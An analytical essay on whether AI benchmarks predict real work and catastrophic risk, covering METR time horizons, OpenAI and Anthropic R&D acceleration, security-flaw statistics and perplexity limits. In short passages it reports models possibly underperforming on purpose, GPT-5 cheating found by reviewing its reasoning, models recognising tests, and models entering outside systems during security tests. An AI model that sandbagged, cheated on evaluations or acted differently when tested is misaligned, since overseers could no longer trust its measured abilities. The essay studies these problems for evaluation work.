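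Google's figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. It resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety and security report, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that people remain involved even where some components are becoming automated. In a commentary on the report, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi calls this Google's first overall assessment of how far it has automated its own machine learning research, and complains that many of the report's scores are hard to interpret.

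A large part of Naam's gap could come from which people are timed. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. He replies that his gaps are far more than tenfold, but dividing them by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times, or about two doublings. METR's horizons currently double every 3.6 months, so on this reading, work inside the companies is six or seven months behind the benchmark.

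Dividing by ten is fair if OpenAI and Google were estimating how long the work would take a researcher who knows the code. If they meant a competent outsider, the full gap remains. ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold error in METR's own times, which would change the gap of 33 to anything from 14 to 76.

The predicted horizons add some uncertainty because Naam converts index scores into hours using the rule that five points double the horizon. The nine-hour prediction for OpenAI extends this rule beyond the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart, which is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

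### Why the gap is wider at 80% than at 50%

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check, because two success rates determine the 50% horizon and the steepness β of METR's curve. The October odds of success are 0.85 for tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and 0.54 for those in the four-to-eight-hour band. If each band is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds by 0.63, which makes β about 0.66. The same calculation for March gives a steeper curve, with β about 1.

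| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes in the last row matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since he had raised OpenAI's number to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools.

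At 50% success the gap is much smaller. METR's 27 hours for the best public models is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated for OpenAI's agents, though the comparison is loose because the models may not be the same. OpenAI's result falls within the range of 1.5 to 5.4 hours that METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers implied for insiders' work. That range is wide, so a result could easily fall within it. Still, the match suggests that adjusting the benchmark down for insiders' familiarity with their work would have given a reasonable estimate of the level at OpenAI, while taking the 27 hours at face value would not.

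The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in success rates when it is calculated from tasks that all take at least two hours. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes, because the curve would be steeper. The 50% horizon would rise only from 133 minutes to 144.

Unclear requests also affect the 80% horizon most. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a METR curve with β equal to 1, tasks with a 94% success rate are a quarter as long as tasks with an 80% rate, so the measured 80% horizon falls by a factor of four. The 50% horizon falls by less than a third. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he reports that uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions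 much.

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, so a fair comparison of ability has to leave out vague requests. But employees often get vague requests, and a good employee asks what the boss meant, so it isn't obvious that such requests should be left out when judging performance at work. OpenAI's November figures don't count a task as a success if a human had to intervene, whether a researcher answered one question from the agent or rewrote half the code. An employer who doesn't mind answering questions should therefore expect a success rate above 46%.

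### Whether work is falling further behind the benchmarks

A critic of Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, argued that METR's horizons, Epoch AI's index and another benchmark all show exponential growth and so point to very short AI timelines. Hanania replies by citing Naam's chart as a sign that such graphs can mislead. A constant gap is a weak answer, since, as Naam points out, even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

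Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He writes that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than would be predicted by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress. He calculates that the forecast's horizons are now more than a hundred times too long for real work.

The calculated 80% horizon supports his view, but the 50% horizon supports it much less. OpenAI's own version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or about 9.6 points in seven months. Under the five-point rule, horizons should have doubled 1.9 times between March and October. The calculated 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times, or once every five months, which is slower than predicted but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at finishing long tasks some of the time,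 but not much more dependable on short ones, although the calculation is weakest for short tasks.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could distort these trends in either direction. OpenAI found that staff delegated more high-level and long-running work as the year went on. If the tasks in each time band also got harder, the success rates understate the agents' progress. But between January and August, use also grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, which have the highest success rates in the table. A shift towards those tasks would raise the average even if the agents hadn't improved. For example, if success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, a team's overall rate would rise from 36% with one monitoring job for every four coding jobs to 57% with three for every two.

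OpenAI warns that the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect such changes. It could find out how much by giving the current agents a fixed sample of the requests from March.

### When one step gets faster and the rest don't

Even a correct success rate for tasks doesn't show how much faster the whole project goes. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time and becomes the bottleneck. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, gives the size of the effect. If a step takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

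1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Making half of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.8. Making that half instantaneous would only double the speed.

Measuring the speed of a whole research organisation is harder still. Infobae reports that METR judged that AI use explains about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. As The Rundown AI points out, METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't settle the disagreement.

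Software security is a clearer example of a bottleneck, because some people find flaws and others fix them. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Anyone who predicted a surge from a benchmark of how well models find flaws would have been right.

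Finding a flaw makes software safer only if someone writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is a fix rate of about 4%. Some of the reports must be recent, and maintainers will get to more of them. But many maintainers are volunteers, and finding flaws faster doesn't give them more time to write fixes.

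The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% while the number of recorded flaws more than doubled to about 100,000. The number exploited therefore also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. Finding many more flaws has not yet led to fewer attacks. These figures don't show that the search did harm, because the flaws were already in the software when AI found them.

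An organisation can fix security flaws faster if it has the staff. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. A model's flaw-finding score could therefore predict its benefit fairly well for Microsoft but poorly for a small volunteer project.

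### A large program rewritten in 11 days

Some large projects have gone well from start to finish. Jarred Sumner described one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). With one engineer supervising, Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines of code.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read them all in eight hours, the engineer would have had to get through 100 lines a minute, so they can't have checked the code by reading all of it. Supervision at that speed has to rely mostly on automatic checks.

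A translated program is unusually easy to check automatically because the old program defines what the new one should do. An agent can run both on the same input and compare the results. It can also divide the work into thousands of pieces and go back to any that fail. The people who wrote the original had already worked out what users wanted and which features were worth building, so nobody had to do that again.

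The Bun port was a whole project, far longer than any task in METR's collection, but most of it could be checked against something like an answer key. METR's horizons on checkable tasks would have predicted its success better than OpenAI's 25% for inference code, even though the 25% comes from real work. The port is also a single case, and people are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they gave up. It shows that agents can finish some very large jobs, but not how often they do.

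### Productivity in the whole economy

If AI were completing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should eventually rise. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI so far "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

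Neither figure measures how useful the models are. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the models it later runs turn out to be useful. Only the productivity gains depend on whether AI gets work done.

Those gains could be small even if benchmarks predicted success at individual tasks perfectly. Suppose tasks that make up 4% of a country's working hours take a quarter less time with AI. That saves 1% of the country's labour. If firms take two years to adopt the tools, the saving adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is easy to miss amid normal variation in the statistics. The gain will be smaller if workers spend the saved time waiting for a colleague's approval, and it may not appear in the statistics at all if they use the time to do the same work more carefully.

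National figures also combine all models and all uses, so researchers can't use them to compare the output of people using a model that scores 95% on GPQA with that of people using one that scores 80%. That comparison would require records from firms or teams that do similar work with different models.

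## Whether risk judgments should rest on whole-task measurement

Judgments about AI risk depend heavily on tests. An employer who is unsure about an agent can try it for a month and record the results, but someone judging whether a model could help an attacker shut down a power grid can't wait for records of real use, because the harm would already have happened. Many researchers think these tests should measure whole tasks.

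In 2023 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks of agents on "consequential real-world tasks", excluding tests like MMLU. It offered roughly $300,000 to $3 million for each and had awarded $25 million by July 2024. The benchmarks were meant to help people judge whether agents could soon replace professionals in much of the labour market, kill thousands of people or destroy billions of dollars in value, or hugely speed up research, especially AI research.

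Open Philanthropy wanted new tests mainly because existing scores didn't settle arguments about AI risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts who worried about AI catastrophes and experts who didn't had made the same forecasts of future MMLU scores. They disagreed about what the scores would mean, so even a perfect score couldn't resolve the dispute. Open Philanthropy was looking for tests on which a high score would make a sceptic take the danger seriously and a low score would reassure a worried expert for the time being. As an extreme example, it cited AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to give an AI system the job of making a million dollars.

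Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* of February 2025 states in one heading that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play". It was broader than the funder's earlier call, and offered to fund research into evaluation methods and better access to models for outside testers, as well as benchmarks related to global catastrophes.

The case for whole-task measurement has four premises. Decisions about risk concern outcomes, such as whether an attack succeeds. Tests that are closer to the outcome predict it better. Skill scores don't determine how often a model succeeds at whole tasks. Developers can also train models to do well on skill tests more easily than on whole-task tests. All four premises have some merit, but their weaknesses matter more when assessing the risk of catastrophes than when assessing office work.

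### Tests can only stand in for a catastrophe

Risk decisions concern outcomes, but nobody can let someone try to kill thousands of people to find out whether a model could help. Open Philanthropy allowed designers to simulate parts of an agent's environment for safety, as long as they departed from reality as little as possible. The novice biology trial likewise used a set of tasks that together stood in for producing a virus.

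METR's tasks are further from any real danger. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic describes METR's time-horizon test as "an idealized setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences". The practical choice is therefore among stand-ins that resemble the danger to different degrees. A simulated power company might run the same software as a real one but have no employee who might notice something odd and unplug a machine.

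Harm also depends on whether anyone attempts it and whether safeguards stop them, and ability tests measure neither. Open Philanthropy deliberately asked only how well agents do when they don't refuse. Suppose a model completes 80% of simulated attacks but its safeguards block 99% of the requests for help with them. A single request then leads to a successful attack 0.8% of the time. If every request has the same independent chance, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 86 requests. A developer needs to know the model's ability, the block rate and the number of attempts, and a more realistic simulated attack improves only the estimate of ability.

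### Closer tests cost more and take longer

Tests that resemble an outcome don't always predict it better. In the revised hiring figures, work samples predicted job performance hardly better than general ability tests did. A realistic test may predict less well than expected partly because it has so few tasks. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points on a test of 20 independent tasks, compared with about 2 points on a test of 500 independent short questions.

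The time needed to build a benchmark is an even bigger problem, because AI agents can improve a lot in the meantime. Open Philanthropy expected its grants to run for between six months and two years. In November 2026, METR measured time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, they become about three times as long in six months and about a hundred times as long in two years. Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks in each benchmark to take an expert a few hours or more. Tasks of three or four hours would have been far too hard for the agents of 2023, but they do little to show the limits of models with a horizon of 27 hours.

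The premise that has held up best is that skill scores alone can't predict levels of success, such as whether a model will complete 10% or 60% of attacks. But some safety decisions need only a ranking. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's February risk report addressed the danger from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". If the strongest model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, weaker ones shouldn't be either, and a test that ranks models correctly can identify the weaker ones. A ranking doesn't help in the same way with a model stronger than any before it, and such models are the usual reason for a safety review.

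### Late alarms and hidden ability

A whole-task score can stay near zero while a model gets steadily better at the parts. In a 100-step attack where any mistake causes failure, cutting the error rate per step from 3% to 1% raises the success rate from about 5% to 37%, and cutting it to 0.5% raises it to 61%. Someone who measured only completed attacks would see little cause for concern until shortly before such attacks became common, whereas tests of single steps would have shown the error rate falling all along.

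Open Philanthropy knew of this problem. Scores on several language-model benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and it couldn't rule out similar jumps on agent benchmarks. It suggested giving partial credit, asking experts to rate how close the agent came, counting how often a person had to help, or starting the agent with part of the work already done.

One early test shows why partial credit is useful. An agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the volunteer online and wrote a reasonable email, but the fake web page it made didn't look convincing. Scoring the attempt simply as a failure would have hidden that the agent fell short on only part of the job. Partial credit in effect turns a whole-task test into a set of component tests, but the components come from the dangerous task rather than from an exam.

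An agent that fails a task might also have succeeded with better software, more time or more money than the testers gave it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. A poor set-up probably affects results on long tasks more than on exam questions, because a faulty tool or a low spending limit can ruin hours of work, while a multiple-choice question needs almost no set-up.

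Models might also fail on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one way METR checked for this before GPT-5's release. METR had an AI review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming deliberately. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model, and expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

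Long tasks are harder to produce in bulk than exam questions, but a developer with a large set of automatically scored tasks can train on them directly. Open Philanthropy considered the argument that its benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but went ahead because it judged the benefits to be greater. Keeping the tasks secret reduces training towards the test, but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

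Critics such as Naam mainly object that benchmarks make AI look more capable at real work than it is. Errors can also lead people to underestimate danger. In 2026, models from several developers entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) discusses the Claude models involved.

### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

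An invented example shows why a developer might want both kinds of test. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous in some particular way. A skill test flags 95% of the dangerous models but clears only 50% of the safe ones, because many safe models can state the relevant facts but can't use them. A whole-task test clears 95% of the safe models but flags only 60% of the dangerous ones, because testers often fail to bring out a model's full ability.

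| Out of 1,000 models | Skill test | Whole-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared | 5 | 40 |
| Safe models cleared | 450 | 855 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Dangerous models flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Safe models flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 17% | 57% |

Of the 455 models that pass the skill test, five (1.1%) are dangerous. The other percentages are calculated the same way. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of safety when it comes from the skill test, and a fail is stronger evidence of danger when it comes from the whole-task test.

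Which test is more useful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold back any model with more than about a 2% (1 in 51) chance of being dangerous. The skill test can then change the decision, because the models it clears fall below that cut-off. Models cleared by the whole-task test alone still have a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, so the developer would hold them back anyway. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and the developer should hold back only the models that the whole-task test flags.

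The developer could also give every model the cheap skill test and run the whole-task test only on the 545 that the skill test flags. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, a model that both tests flag has a 72% chance of being dangerous. A model that the skill test flags and the whole-task test clears has an 8% chance, slightly below the 10% chance before any testing. Adding the whole-task test therefore makes a second flag much more convincing than the first alone, but a pass does little more than cancel out the first flag. If a model hides its ability, it may well do so on both tests, and their errors would then be related.

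The skill test in the example is useful for ruling out danger only because half of the safe models do badly on it. It loses that use once almost all new models do well. If a test flags every dangerous model and 98% of the safe ones, a flagged model has a 10.2% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as the developer's estimate before the test. Written virology tests may already be close to this point, since o3 had outscored most specialists on them by 2025.

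In practice, testers don't know the error rates of either kind of test. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, they would need a set of models already known to be dangerous, and no such set exists for catastrophic abilities. Evidence that a test predicts real harm therefore has to come from argument and from lesser harms that researchers can observe.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

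A company can observe the speed of its own AI research, so research speed ought to be a good case for whole-task measurement. Anthropic has set a threshold for it. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company crosses that threshold when its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

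Anthropic's 2023 safety policy proposed test tasks that an expert could complete in about two to eight hours, according to Open Philanthropy's call from that year. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, and the company had become less confident that it was still below the threshold.

In its public risk report that month, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

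Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

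METR published its longer study of Anthropic, which found the 1.9-fold acceleration, on the same day in November. The study's main public evidence was Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's capability index, which used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

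This result depends on which models are included. With only the released models, according to thezvi, one could still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with perfect whole-task tests but no access to those models would have missed this evidence.

METR gave reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, Infobae reports. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact, according to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. OpenAI's internal records make the first concern plausible, since its agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training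 runs than at writing some kinds of code.

The 1.9 also compares two slopes, so it depends on whether equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability, which nobody can verify directly. The mix of tests matters too. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it has more agent and coding tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the upper end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding agents matter more for whether AI can speed up its own development.

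Even an exact figure of 1.9 wouldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which covers only the speed-up caused by AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and 80% of the additional 0.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7, just short of the threshold of two. But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025, so a comparison with that period leaves out part of its effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

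METR also had evidence about whole pieces of work. It saw staff surveys, internal documents on what AI had contributed by itself, and counts of the code that people and agents had produced, and it held about 15 interviews. None of this evidence included a comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI, so an index built from benchmark scores was the clearest series of measurements over time.

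The public can check even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers of the public version therefore have to rely on the index more than METR did, and otherwise on METR's judgment.

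### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Another proposal would base limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which is even further from real work than an exam. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree not to go beyond a certain level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

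Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text it hasn't trained on, one small piece at a time, and records the probability the model gave to each piece before seeing it. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over all the pieces. If a model gives the next three pieces probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the average is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.15, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between about two equally likely continuations.

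Pachocki published approximate figures for OpenAI's models and described the abilities that appeared at each level. The perplexities in the table are based on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of written reasoning |
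| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

He argues for perplexity by pointing to the weaknesses of task-based tests. GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks that distinguished GPT-2 from GPT-3, and running most modern benchmarks on the older models would make little sense. A tester can calculate perplexity for all three models. Also, nobody can write a test for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. If new abilities tend to appear as perplexity falls, a limit on perplexity could make developers stop and look for them.

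But the measure can't be used to predict which abilities a model will have. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. A regulator who knew only that a model had reached 0.69 would have good reason to order more tests but wouldn't know whether to start with biology or cybersecurity.

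Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from later training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On GPQA, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 scored 39% and GPT-5.2 scored 92%. For comparing these two models, perplexity was a worse guide to ability than the exam or even their release dates. Pachocki himself explains that training a model to reason in writing greatly improves what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity.

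Comparing companies' scores is harder still, because OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which other developers presumably can't use, and because a score also depends on how a model divides text into pieces. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports objections from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and from Microsoft's head of AI, who says the labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki hasn't proposed a figure or a date for the first limit.

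A perplexity limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, and the model's official score would barely change.

A perplexity limit would also reverse the usual incentive to inflate test scores, because a developer would gain from a score worse than its model's ability warrants. It might get such a score by leaving text similar to the test set out of the training data, which could worsen the model's predictions on the test while barely reducing its ability elsewhere.

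Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so these objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. Perplexity could be a reasonable tripwire for models that improve through larger or better initial training, as OpenAI's have again since GPT-5.3. A limit would also need tests of what finished agents can do, to cover improvement that comes after initial training.

### How developers and reviewers combine the evidence

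Anthropic's safety reviews already use several kinds of evidence. The company introduced its capability index in the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, draws on Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.6, early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, METR's own time horizons and its general impressions of the model in public use. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

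METR doesn't put these into a formula. It calls its conclusions in the November study subjective and reports considerable disagreement within its team. "Subjective" is a fair description, since a formula would need error rates that nobody knows. Without a formula, two careful reviewers could reach different decisions from the same results. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) listed understanding better how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities as one of the organisation's aims.

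Ability is also only one part of a developer's safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its chapter on misaligned models. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, which tests of ability can help to establish. Others are that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm. Evidence for those claims has to come from how models behave and from attempts to defeat the safeguards, not from tests of ability.

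Anthropic says the limitations of its argument include the possibilities that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models grow and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. More realistic tasks may help with the second problem, because a model is less likely to behave differently if it doesn't recognise the task as a test. They don't help with sudden changes, which can make any result out of date when the next model arrives.

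The novice biology trial is evidence only about the models of mid-2025, so its result will soon be out of date. Developers can't run such a trial before every release, but they could use short tests to decide when another is needed. If a new model answers laboratory questions no better than the models in the trial did, the old result probably still applies. If it does much better, someone should repeat the trial. This works only while the short test still contains questions that the older models got wrong.
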